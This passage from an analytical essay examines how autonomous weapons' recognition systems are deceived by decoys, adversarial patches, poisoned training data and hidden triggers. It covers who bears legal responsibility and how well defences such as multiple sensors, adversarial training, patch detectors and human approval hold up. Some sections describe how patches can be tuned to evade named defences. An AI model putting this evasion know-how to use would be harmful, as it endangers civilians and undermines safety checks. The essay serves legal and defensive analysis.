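Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law can't hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons that people operate. Enemies have pretended to be civilians for centuries, and nobody calls a rifle unlawful because the soldier holding it can be fooled. This rebuts the claim that a weapon is unlawful merely because it can be deceived. It doesn't show that the risk is the same for both kinds of weapon, because it compares one weapon with one soldier and leaves out what happens when thousands of weapons share a flaw. Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that banning any weapon an enemy can deceive would reward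 the enemy for deceiving it, but using a weapon that is easy to deceive rewards the enemy too.

Heller thinks critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and stays calm. In one of their examples, two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, expects a soldier to understand the scene better than a machine would. Heller asks what happens if the soldier hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die. He concedes that if the toys look real and the mother shouts nothing to reveal that the children are playing, a person is more likely than a machine to recognise it. But a person who can understand a scene may still fail to understand it in combat.

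That correction is fair, and the grass cutters in Afghanistan support it. Heller is less careful about machines. His evidence that they can spot weapons is a security product that reportedly recognises some types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Its makers designed it for people walking through doorways, where a rifle is much easier to find than in a ditch under smoke. He also argues that combatants would have stopped pretending to be civilians if soldiers could generally tell. But a trick that takes little to attempt, as decoys do, can survive even if it rarely works, so its survival doesn't show that soldiers are bad at detecting it.

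Trabucco and Heller say that whether soldiers or machines are better at detecting such pretence is an empirical question, and they are right that nobody has answered it. They illustrate the research they want with two scenes, a civilian truck carrying building supplies and the women cutting grass, but nobody in either scene is trying to deceive. A machine could easily outperform soldiers in both and still do worse than they would against an enemy who has studied the machine.

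How much worse depends on how often the enemy can use his trick. Suppose a machine errs in 1% of ordinary encounters and in 90% of those where the enemy uses a trick made for it. Suppose soldiers err in 5% of ordinary encounters and in 20% of those with the trick. If the trick appears in a share $a$ of encounters, the machine makes fewer errors only while

$$0.01(1-a) + 0.9a < 0.05(1-a) + 0.2a,$$

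which means while $a$ is below about 5.4%. The numbers are invented, but they show how both camps can be right about different wars. Against an enemy who hasn't found the weakness, replacing soldiers with the machine would prevent four errors in every 100 encounters. Once he has found it and painted his trucks, the advantage can disappear within days, and the average from last month's tests will not reveal it.

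The consequences of deceiving an autonomous weapon depend as much on where it is used as on the enemy. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that even a weapon unable to tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful against tanks in a remote desert, where there are no civilians. If a trick defeats the whole fleet there, the deployer loses his drones and perhaps the battle. On a road that soldiers share with buses, the same failure could kill people in many places before the first report came back.

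## Who is responsible in law when a deceived weapon hits the wrong target?

The side that activates an autonomous weapon is normally legally responsible for what it hits, even if the enemy deceived the weapon. Responsibility can shift to the deceiver if he uses the weapon's errors to direct its fire. Some lawyers think it should also shift if he can foresee that the deception will cause harm. No treaty addresses the question specifically and no court appears to have decided it, so much of the answer still rests on legal argument.

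In a Lieber Institute article, Jonathan Kwik imagines a massacre in which sentry guns mistake villagers' turtle figurines for rifles. The occupying army, Alpha, owned the guns and switched them on but knew nothing about the turtles. Its enemy, Beta, handed out the turtles because it wanted the guns to fire on the villagers, but it fired no shots and never touched the guns. The legal question is which of them attacked the villagers.

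Each side's duties to protect civilians depend on whether it counts as an attacker. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and the strictest duties in Article 57, such as verifying the target, bind only the side that attacks. (The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, though they accept many of its rules as customary law.) A side that is not attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh their deaths against the military advantage. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) worries that each side will regard the other as the attacker, and that neither will weigh the civilian deaths.

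### The deployer remains the attacker

Most countermeasures are lawful ruses. A 2013 Harvard manual on air and missile warfare lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" as examples of such ruses, and Kwik thinks this describes adversarial patterns very well. On this view, any violence that follows is still an attack by the side that deployed the weapon, just as a side that drops a bomb is still the attacker when misdirection makes the bomb miss.

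The deployer therefore has to expect deception and prepare for it. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, reads Article 57 as requiring deployers to do everything feasible to protect weapons from known kinds of cyber interference that would make them indiscriminate. A deployer who releases badly poisoned weapons could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. Deployers keep these duties even if the deceiver breaks the law, as they would if the enemy used human shields. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2025) calls it a fallacy that one side's duties depend on the other side's compliance.

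This default works well for tricks like zebra stripes and plywood launchers, because the deployer knows that the enemy paints trucks and builds dummies. It works less well when a careful deployer could not have found the fault. Kwik points out that a detector with a hidden trigger can pass the legal review that Article 36 requires for every new weapon, even if the review is done in good faith.

How far the deployer can be excused depends on how the detector was built. Kwik finds a breach easier to argue if the developers gathered their data recklessly than if a very sophisticated enemy got past reasonable security. Even rich armies face this risk. The Pentagon, for example, has used online gig workers to label images for a drone project.

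### Taking control and turning aside

The *Oslo Manual* of 2020 comes closest to a rule for these cases. It is a non-binding document in which a group of experts set out how they think the law applies to new military technology. Under its Rule 45, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as he controls it. A hacker who seizes a drone and fires its missile is the attacker and must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

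Someone who deceives a weapon seldom controls it so completely. The commentary on Rule 45 also covers partial control, which Kwik summarises as follows:

| What the deceiver does | Who has the attacker's duties |
|---|---|
| Knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon attack a target, or type of target, that he has chosen | The deceiver |
| Intends the weapon to attack civilians or to strike indiscriminately | The deceiver |
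| Foreseeably makes the weapon indiscriminate, without intending to | Apparently the deployer |

If both sides are still contesting control, the commentary allows that it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

The same deaths can therefore be one side's attack or the other's, depending on what the deceiver wanted. Kwik finds this reasoning more typical of criminal law than of rules about who attacked whom, but he sees a precedent in cyber warfare. A line of code, like a sticker, is harmless in itself. Judging it only by its effects risked blaming people for harm they could not have foreseen, so the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, another expert text, limits the term "cyber attack" to operations that can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects.

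Boothby calls it a parry when a defender turns a weapon away from its intended target without taking it over to use as his own. The defender does not then become the attacker. Boothby's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) mentions the electronic warfare that makes incoming missiles miss in Ukraine. If the defender deflects a missile without directing it at something else, Boothby thinks it may be difficult to call that an attack. If he takes complete control of the missile and uses it to cause death or damage, there is a strong argument that he has become the attacker. Boothby expects many cases in between to be hard to decide, and hopes Kwik's newly funded research project will bring some clarity.

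Beta's use of the turtles falls between Boothby's two clear cases. Beta never had complete control of the guns, because it could not aim or stop them. But it did more than parry an attack without choosing where it would land, because it chose who would carry the turtles.

Boothby and Kwik broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because much of the thinking on the subject comes from a small circle of experts. Boothby commented on drafts of Kwik's 2024 article and was a main contributor to the *Tallinn Manual*.

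### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik proposes deciding the cases in between by what the deceiver was trying to do and what harm they could foresee. He distinguishes five strategies, and the table in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* pairs them with states of mind from criminal law. "Reckless" here means that the deceiver suspects harm is likely and goes ahead anyway.

| What the deceiver wants | His state of mind about harm | Is he the attacker? |
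|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires on the deployer's own forces | Intends to harm them, and may know of or be reckless about harm to civilians | Yes |
| The weapon fires on civilians | Intends to harm them | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | Intends no particular harm, but may know of it or be reckless | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee harm |
| The weapon overlooks his forces | None | No, on the usual reading |
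| The weapon becomes less accurate in any way | At most reckless | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee harm |

Making the enemy's weapons fire on his own tanks is lawful in principle, because tanks are military objectives. But the deceiver takes on all the duties of an attacker. He must check that the weapon will fire on lawful targets and judge whether the harm to civilians will be excessive. He must also do what is feasible to reduce that harm, for instance by setting off a hidden trigger only when few civilians are nearby. Making a weapon fire on civilians is unlawful and may be a war crime.

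Kwik disagrees with the *Oslo Manual* about deceivers who don't care what the weapon hits. Suppose a deceiver uses a pattern that makes a drone detect nonexistent tanks and waste its munitions, some of which foreseeably hit civilians. Under the manual, the deployer apparently remains the attacker because the deceiver did not intend to hit them. Kwik would treat the deceiver as the attacker. He argues that even the most reasonable deployer often cannot detect such a pattern before it takes effect, so the duty to protect civilians should pass to the side that knows about the pattern.

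That argument could apply well beyond software. Kwik's historical example of this strategy is the false intelligence that British agents fed Germany during the Second World War, which caused German bombs to fall on civilian neighbourhoods. He presumes that Britain wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets. His framework covers only countermeasures designed for AI, but a convincing false report is also hard to detect in time. If foreseeable harm is enough to make the deceiver an attacker, many ordinary ruses would count as attacks too. Kwik can avoid this by treating patterns as a special case, but then two deceptions that put the same people in the same danger would fall under different rules.

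Deception that makes a weapon less accurate in general causes similar difficulties. Smoke that blinds a guided munition may send it into an empty field or a populated area, and the side that made the smoke has little control over which. Kwik says that laying a smokescreen is not in itself an attack. But if a deceiver knows that his pattern will confuse an anti-personnel weapon in a city, he can expect it to shoot civilians. This kind of deception can succeed even if every shot lands in an empty field, because a deployer who stops trusting his weapons may withdraw them.

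Timing also affects what a deceiver can foresee. Someone who poisons training data may not know where or when the deployer will use the weapon. If the poisoning makes a detector overconfident, and the deployer plans to use it next month, Kwik thinks it unreasonable to require the deceiver to calculate proportionality now. A hidden trigger is much more likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver chooses the moment and knows what will follow. False messages fed into a drone swarm are among the hardest cases, since neither side may be able to predict how the swarm will react.

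### The turtles, a decoy and a patch

Under Kwik's framework, Beta attacked the villagers. It wanted civilians to die, so it violated the ban on attacking civilians, and the operation's planners could face prosecution. The ban can apply even if the villagers are Beta's own citizens. Violence against them hardly seems to be "against the adversary", but Article 49 expressly applies the rules on attacks to a country's own territory while the enemy controls it.

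Kwik and the *Oslo Manual* differ if the story changes slightly. Suppose Beta hangs the turtles in trees beside the road, which villagers use every day. It wants the guns to waste their ammunition while its soldiers slip past, and it doesn't want to hurt anyone. Under the manual, Alpha would apparently still be the attacker. Kwik would say that Beta was, because it could foresee the villagers' deaths.

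Alpha may still be at fault in either version. Kwik holds that a deployer must still monitor his weapons and intervene if they endanger civilians, even when the deceiver is the attacker, but this duty covers only deceptions he can foresee and identify. Alpha may have been unable to prevent the first shots, but the later deaths are much harder to excuse if the guns kept firing for ten minutes while an officer could have switched them off. Alpha could also hardly claim it had no warning, because researchers published the original turtle experiment in 2018.

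Now suppose one side places an inflatable launcher beside a road that civilians use. Decoys are lawful ruses, and Kwik did not design his framework for them. If it did apply, the result would depend on whether harm to civilians was reasonably foreseeable. Say that a decoy draws a drone with probability 0.8, that a quarter of the drones miss and hit the road, and that a civilian vehicle is there a tenth of the time. The chance that one decoy leads to a strike on civilians is

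$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.02.$$

Whether a strike on civilians counts as foreseeable depends on whether a lawyer looks at one decoy or the whole programme. A 2% risk from one decoy may seem too remote, but if the deceiver sets out 100 such decoys and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one strike on civilians is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Kwik acknowledges that the required level of certainty is hard to specify.

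The deceiver should move the decoys away from the road if he can, because he has a duty of constant care even when he is not attacking. If he counted as an attacker, he would also have to give up the decoys if the expected harm was excessive. The deployer weighs the expected harm to civilians against the advantage he reasonably expects from destroying a launcher, even though destroying a decoy gives him none. If both sides meet these duties and a drone still hits a bus, it is possible that nobody has broken the law.

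The easiest case is a patch that only hides a soldier, which on the usual reading is not an attack because it makes the weapon less violent. A broader reading would count anything that seriously damages the deployer's military operations, and some lawyers use similar reasoning to treat a cyber operation that disables air defences as an attack. Applying this reading to patches would come close to treating effective camouflage as an attack, which seems a good reason to reject it. Kwik adds that the choice between the two readings makes little practical difference, because hiding a soldier adds little risk to civilians.

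### Proving what the deceiver knew

The framework depends on the deceiver's state of mind, which Boothby and Kwik admit will be hard to establish. The deceiver can remove the pattern after it has worked, and governments classify evidence. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique. A hidden trigger gives the deceiver so much control that he almost certainly wanted the result, whereas a pattern that only lowers accuracy reveals less about his intent.

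The deployer will hold most of the technical evidence and may be the only one able to analyse what went wrong, but it also has an interest in blaming the enemy. An army whose guns shot villagers because of a badly trained detector could claim that the enemy had planted a figurine to fool it. Independent investigators would need the weapon's logs, its software and the object, and few armies would hand these over during a war. Kwik answers that the framework mainly helps people who want to obey the law and need to know their duties before they act.

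Deciding which side attacked also doesn't settle whether anyone committed a crime. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, so a commander who honestly trusted a properly tested weapon may escape punishment even if his state has to answer for the deaths. Kwik leaves out this requirement when he says that a deployer could be responsible for releasing poisoned weapons. Boothby asks whether criminal law can sensibly be applied at all if both sides used AI. In his example, one side's weapon chooses its own target, but the other side's automated defence interferes with it and makes it attack civilians.

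When software only advises a human, legal responsibility also depends on the human's judgement. Kwik would ask whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the corrupted advice, and whether the deceiver could foresee that the operator would follow it. An operator who had only a map is easier to excuse than one who had the video open but did not look at it.

### Can anyone commit perfidy against a machine?

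If soldiers wear Kwik's patterned sunglasses to pass for ICRC staff and then destroy an autonomous tank, they exploit the legal protection given to aid workers. Is this perfidy?

Whether or not deceiving a machine can count as perfidy, destroying an empty tank probably does not breach Article 37, because it does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Kwik mentions the term "simple perfidy" for betrayals that bring only a military advantage, and considers them undesirable because they undermine the law's protections. The case is harder if the soldiers get past the tank and kill the troops behind it.

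Kwik prefers to read the article as requiring a deceived human, since a machine only follows its programming. This reading also keeps the crime narrow, which is desirable when a conviction could mean prison. Under it, a computed pattern resembles camouflage, because nobody looking at the soldiers would mistake them for aid workers.

On the opposing view, the weapon is an extension of the deployer's will. Engineers and commanders decided to trust certain signs when they programmed the tank to spare aid workers, so the soldiers betray that trust even if no human is watching. The purpose of the rule also supports this view, because perfidy is dangerous in that betrayed armies stop respecting the signs that protect people. If fighters keep exploiting a weapon's "ICRC" label, the deployer may stop the weapon from acting on it, and real aid workers would lose that protection.

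This argument is strongest for signs that people use. If a fighter paints a red cross on an ammunition truck to get past a drone, real ambulances become less safe, and a separate ban on misusing the emblem applies whether or not he deceives anyone. The argument is weaker for the sunglasses, because the deployer can retrain the tank to ignore the pattern without changing how it responds to real red crosses, although a deployer in a hurry might remove the protection altogether.

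Perfidy is easier to argue if the deception misleads a person through the software. Suppose the sunglasses make the software label the soldiers as aid workers on an officer's screen, the officer calls off a strike, and the soldiers then kill his men. Kwik thinks a charge of perfidy might succeed. The same sunglasses could therefore be lawful against an autonomous weapon and unlawful against one that needs human approval. Soldiers would then have less legal protection from this deception when they keep a human out of the decision.

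The deceiver also may not know which label he has triggered. Beta's engineers might discover that soldiers in sunglasses survive, without knowing whether the tank classifies them as aid workers, trees or nothing. Perfidy requires an intent to betray the enemy's confidence in the law's protection, and it is difficult to see how someone could intend to betray a confidence he doesn't know exists. Kwik agrees that intent would be easier to establish if the deceiver had aimed for a protected label.

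But ignorance shouldn't become an easy defence. Engineers who have captured a copy of the detector can look up the label in minutes, and a court might treat a deliberate failure to look as knowledge. Those who have only watched the weapon from a distance have a better excuse. What the engineers knew doesn't matter for many current drones, because their detectors have no label for aid workers or medics, so a soldier whom such a drone overlooks has not claimed any special protection.

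### What states have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, but they have agreed on very little about enemies who deceive these weapons. In 2019 a group of government experts adopted principles under which states developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The experts then spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement.

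The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) contained no rule on deception. It mentioned countermeasures once, in a provision that would let states keep a minimum number of otherwise unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures against them. Other provisions would still affect deceived weapons. The draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Those circumstances presumably include an enemy known to be printing patterns or planting decoys. The draft also called for realistic tests and for limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks.

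The draft's most useful provision for the turtle case would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Sentry guns that shoot people would fall outside that limit, however well they recognised rifles. But the draft only said that states "should" ensure such measures. It also stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which rules out blaming the guns but does not help decide whether Alpha or Beta is responsible.

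The group adopted its final report by consensus at the start of September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States had weakened it. The final version keeps the need for human control and judgement but drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft does not contain the words "reliability" or "predictability", so negotiators must have added them later and then removed them.

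Those deletions matter for deception. The default rule makes the deployer responsible partly because he is supposed to keep his weapons reliable, and without an explicit provision that duty rests on general phrases such as "constant care". Investigators would need traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a weapon did and why, to determine whether a detector was deceived or just worked poorly. The existing law of war still applies, and a state can set stricter rules for itself.

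The governments that opposed stronger wording want to keep their freedom of action. The United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated that the report's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. If other states read the report the same way, it will do little to settle who is legally responsible when a deceived weapon hits the wrong target.

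In November 2026 the Convention's Review Conference could have opened treaty negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

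The conference instead settled for the two-year mandate, under which the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, as Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was "still open". In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, but such a vote cannot override an objection under the Convention.

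The experts could use the two years to write a rule on deception. It might require deployers to test weapons against deliberate deception and keep records that investigators can use. It could also require deceivers to weigh the harm to civilians before redirecting an enemy's weapon. Both duties have some support in existing law, but an army that wants to keep its tests secret would have reason to object to the first, and one that relies on cheap decoys might object to the second.

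## What makes machine recognition harder to deceive?

Adding a different kind of sensor probably does the most to make machine recognition harder to deceive, because paint that misleads a camera has no effect on a radar echo. Software defences work well against tricks their developers have seen, but unevenly against new ones. A person who approves each attack can recognise tricks that no software detects, but only if they have a communications link to the weapon, enough time to decide, and the willingness to overrule the weapon's choice of target. Limits on where and when a weapon may attack do little to prevent deception, but they reduce the number of people a deceived weapon can kill.

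### Several sensors

Zhang and colleagues at RAND imagined a surveillance system that searches for one valuable object using optical images, radar images and intercepted signals. A separate program examines each source, another combines the results, and people review the output. A printed patch might hide the object from the optical program, but it would not fool the radar or signals programs.

The simplest way to combine sensors is a vote. Suppose three sensors each detect a real target 80% of the time and raise a false alarm on 5% of other objects, and their errors are independent.

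| Sensors that must agree | Real targets found | False alarms | Real targets found if one sensor is blinded | Sensors a decoy must fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 14% | 96% | 1 |
| Any two | 90% | 0.7% | 64% | 2 |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% | 0% | 3 |

If at least $k$ of a weapon's $n$ sensors must agree to identify a target, a decoy has to fool $k$ of them, and a real target has to evade $n-k+1$ to stay hidden. Raising $k$ therefore makes decoys harder to build but hiding easier.

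Voting can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive the system. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the accident investigation that two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later made the software keep that record, and investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

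Zhang and colleagues recommend that a military system keep a running model of the objects around it and match every new detection to it. A truck that the radar tracked ten seconds ago should stay in the model even if the camera no longer recognises it. The system can then check again when its sensors disagree, much as a soldier becomes suspicious when wheel tracks are missing.

But each sensor has its own weaknesses. When Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies speakers by voice, it was right 82% of the time on clean recordings but only 32% of the time after they lowered the recordings' sampling rate. Even a 10% cut, which a human listener would not notice, significantly reduced accuracy. A combatant can also switch off his radio so that sensors cannot detect its signal. RAND did not test all three kinds of deception together against a working combined system, so its case for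 combining sensors rests on the difficulty of carrying out several deceptions at once.

Price is another obstacle to using better sensors. A basic attack drone costs about $400 and one with a thermal camera about $2,500, so a deployer could buy six basic drones for the price of one with the better sensor.

A less demanding option is to run the detector on the same image at several sizes. In RAND's desert trial, the printed patches had little effect, and even that disappeared once the drone flew higher and the Jeep looked smaller. Zhang and colleagues think a patch is very unlikely to succeed at every size the deployer might use. The deceiver can respond by computing his pattern for several sizes, as Yan and colleagues did with their printed clothes.

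### Training on deceptive examples

Developers can also search for the changes that do the most damage and train the detector on them. If $L$ is the detector's error on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ is a change from some permitted set $\Delta$, this method, called adversarial training, looks for the settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

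The inner step finds changes in $\Delta$ that cause recognition errors, and the outer step trains the model to correct those errors. The method protects only against changes in $\Delta$, so a deceiver can still use others.

The linear detector from the discussion of adversarial patterns shows how this can go wrong. If he may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest score he can reach is

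$$S - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 10,000 weights of average size 0.01, an attacker who changes each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can lower the score by 1. If training leaves only 500 weights, each of size 0.05, the same change lowers the score by only 0.25. But a patch that turns 200 of those 500 pixels from mid-grey to black or white lowers it by $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 5$, compared with 1 before. The detector also no longer uses the other 9,500 pixels, so it may do worse on ordinary pictures.

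Real networks have more ways to adapt than this, and retraining often works well against a specific trick. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after training on images with metal reflectors. But the test used the same kind of reflectors as the training images, and Zhang and colleagues expected that larger ones could hide a scene altogether.

Researchers also tried keeping spare models in reserve to replace any the enemy stole. Splitting the training data among three models made each weaker. Under attack by an enemy who knew nothing about them, the three models got 10–12% of the images right, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before they reached the network made attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%.

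### Flagging the unfamiliar

A detector could flag a striped truck as unusual even if it has never been trained on one. One common method measures how far an object's features lie from those of the training images. Suppose the trucks in the training data have an average contrast of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a striped truck has a contrast of 0.60. The striped truck is six standard deviations from the average, so the software flags it. Real systems do this with hundreds of features at once.

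The detector's own confidence score is a poor substitute, because a model can give a wrong label a high score, as the experiment with odd poses showed.

Software that flags unfamiliar vehicles is useful only if someone can check what it flags. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary vehicles and 20 trucks painted with stripes pass under a drone, and the software flags 5% of the ordinary vehicles and 90% of the striped trucks. That makes 68 flagged vehicles, 18 of them striped trucks. A person could check them in a few minutes, but a drone without a radio link has to follow a rule. If the rule is to spare anything unfamiliar, painting stripes on a truck will usually protect it. If the rule is to attack, the drone may hit a farmer with a strange load on his trailer.

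Software that flags unusual images also does nothing about deceptions that look normal. A good dummy tank resembles the tanks in the training data, and a fighter in ordinary clothes resembles a civilian. A deceiver who uses a computer to design a printed pattern can include the flagging software in the calculation and look for a pattern that lowers the detection score without looking unusual. No published test appears to show how well any of this works on the detectors in fielded weapons.

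### Spotting the patch

Early adversarial patches were so garish that software could learn to find them. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten describes a test at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 further images, the detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

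But the test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the score shows only that software can find patterns it was trained on. Van Etten calls them "legacy" patches and leaves open whether stealthier ones would escape detection.

In-Q-Tel's related work from 2022 used drone images and 24 patches designed to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans. On average, the patches were 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide. How well they worked was also closely linked to how transparent they were, so fading a patch to make it less conspicuous is likely to weaken it.

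Newer patterns are harder to find. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 94 patches made by 13 methods. Most of the defences locate a patch and blank it out or smooth it over so that the detector can process the rest of the image. The best defence, NutNet, raised the detectors' average precision on people from 0.31 to 0.77.

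The defences helped much less against patches designed to look like natural pictures, such as a dog:

| Patch | No defence | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, conspicuous | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| T-SEA, conspicuous | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| GNAP, natural-looking | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DM-NAP, natural-looking | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

This is less alarming given the left-hand column, which shows that natural-looking patches did far less damage to begin with. The defences had less to repair, and with NutNet and PAD the final scores were higher than against conspicuous patches. A deceiver had to choose between a strong patch that software could remove and a weak one that it often missed.

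Zheng and colleagues then retrained three of the defences on their larger collection. Scores rose by 15 points on average. They also rose, though very unevenly, against two clothing patterns that were not in the training data. Against one of these patterns, the score for a defence called SAC rose from 0.04 to 0.71, while the score for another, Adyolo, rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still lists unfamiliar patches and unfamiliar image noise as weaknesses of existing defences.

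An enemy who knows which defence he faces can design a patch to evade it. Zheng and colleagues defeated several defences this way, including SAC. One defence looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so a smoother patch gets past it. PAD held up well, partly because it uses a large and complicated model, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate a patch that evades it. But PAD needs about 30 seconds for each image, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in that time. Two other defences look for properties that a patch needs to work, so removing those properties also weakens the patch. This principle seems the most promising, although both defences scored poorly against ordinary attacks.

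Some defences also come with a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the enemy uses no more than a stated number of patches of a stated size, and he has no reason to stay within those limits. Zheng and colleagues tested two such defences. Against a single patch, the better one scored 0.69 with one detector, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, scored 0.87.

In a physical test with 30 printed patches, photographed from three to nine metres away, some defences reliably removed the patches. One defence, PAD, did worse than it had in digital tests because it misidentified people as patches and erased them from the image. In a weapon, that error could hide a soldier, or a civilian whose presence should have stopped the attack.

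Blanking out a military-style pattern that covers the whole body also blanks out the person wearing it. Zheng and colleagues left physical tests of patterns printed on clothes and cars to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test of these defences against the recent camouflage designs of Wang, Yan or the Fraunhofer researchers. The deployer could instead treat the pattern as a sign of a soldier, but the enemy could then print it on cheap posters and stick them on fences and buses.

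### The retraining race

Zhang and colleagues compare deception of AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radios and radars. The advantage went to whichever side was first to notice a failure, withdraw the equipment and replace it. They estimate that a correction to an AI system would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install as a software update. Training personnel in new tactics takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the deception, because that depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alarms.

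Noticing is hardest when the trick causes misses. A drone that hits plywood leaves plywood in the video, but a drone that flies past a truck leaves no sign of an error. Suppose 20 disguised trucks use a road each day, people review a share $q$ of the raw video, and a reviewer recognises a disguised truck 90% of the time. The average wait until somebody notices is

$$\frac{1}{20 \times 0.9 \times q}$$

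days. It comes to about five and a half days if people review 1% of the video and about half a day if they review 10%. Speeding up the installation from six hours to one would save far less than the extra reviewers do.

The deployer then needs thousands of pictures of a new paint scheme, according to Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab. Developers might shorten this step by digitally painting stripes onto existing footage, but a model trained that way may do worse on real mud and faded paint.

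If the deployer takes 15 days to notice a new paint design, correct the model and install the correction, and the deceiver changes designs every 30 days, each design works for only the first 15. If the deceiver changes designs every 15 days, every correction arrives too late. But the deceiver has to repaint a whole fleet each time, while the deployer can copy a corrected model to every drone at almost no cost. The deceiver will also eventually run out of simple designs, and a detector trained on ten kinds of stripes may still work on an eleventh.

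### A person who approves the attack

A pilot who looks at a zebra-striped army truck still sees a truck. Requiring human approval therefore defeats most deceptions that fool only software, as long as the software flags the object or the pilot is doing his own search. Three problems weaken this safeguard.

Jamming can cut the link between the pilot and the drone, so the enemy can sometimes remove the human check before he tries to deceive the drone. A deployer can program the drone to abort the attack if it loses the link, but then the enemy can stop the attack by jamming alone.

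One person may also supervise several drones. If each of ten drones flags a target for approval every two minutes, the operator receives one every 12 seconds. If a careful look takes 20 seconds, he has to approve some carelessly or let them lapse. A deceiver can add to this load with a few dozen cheap decoys.

People also tend to accept what a machine suggests. In a simulated flying task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999, some participants had a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when trustworthy instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid were better at monitoring.

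On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

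The Patriot shootdowns involved no deception. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that phase of the war, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to lead to a hit on a friendly aircraft. The crews were also judging symbols on a screen, whereas a drone pilot usually sees a picture of the target. The shootdowns are therefore a better guide to systems that show an officer a map than to those that show video.

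Deployers can reduce this tendency by asking the operator what he sees before they show him the software's label. They could also slip known decoys into his queue to measure how many he approves, though both methods slow him down.

American doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

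### What American rules require

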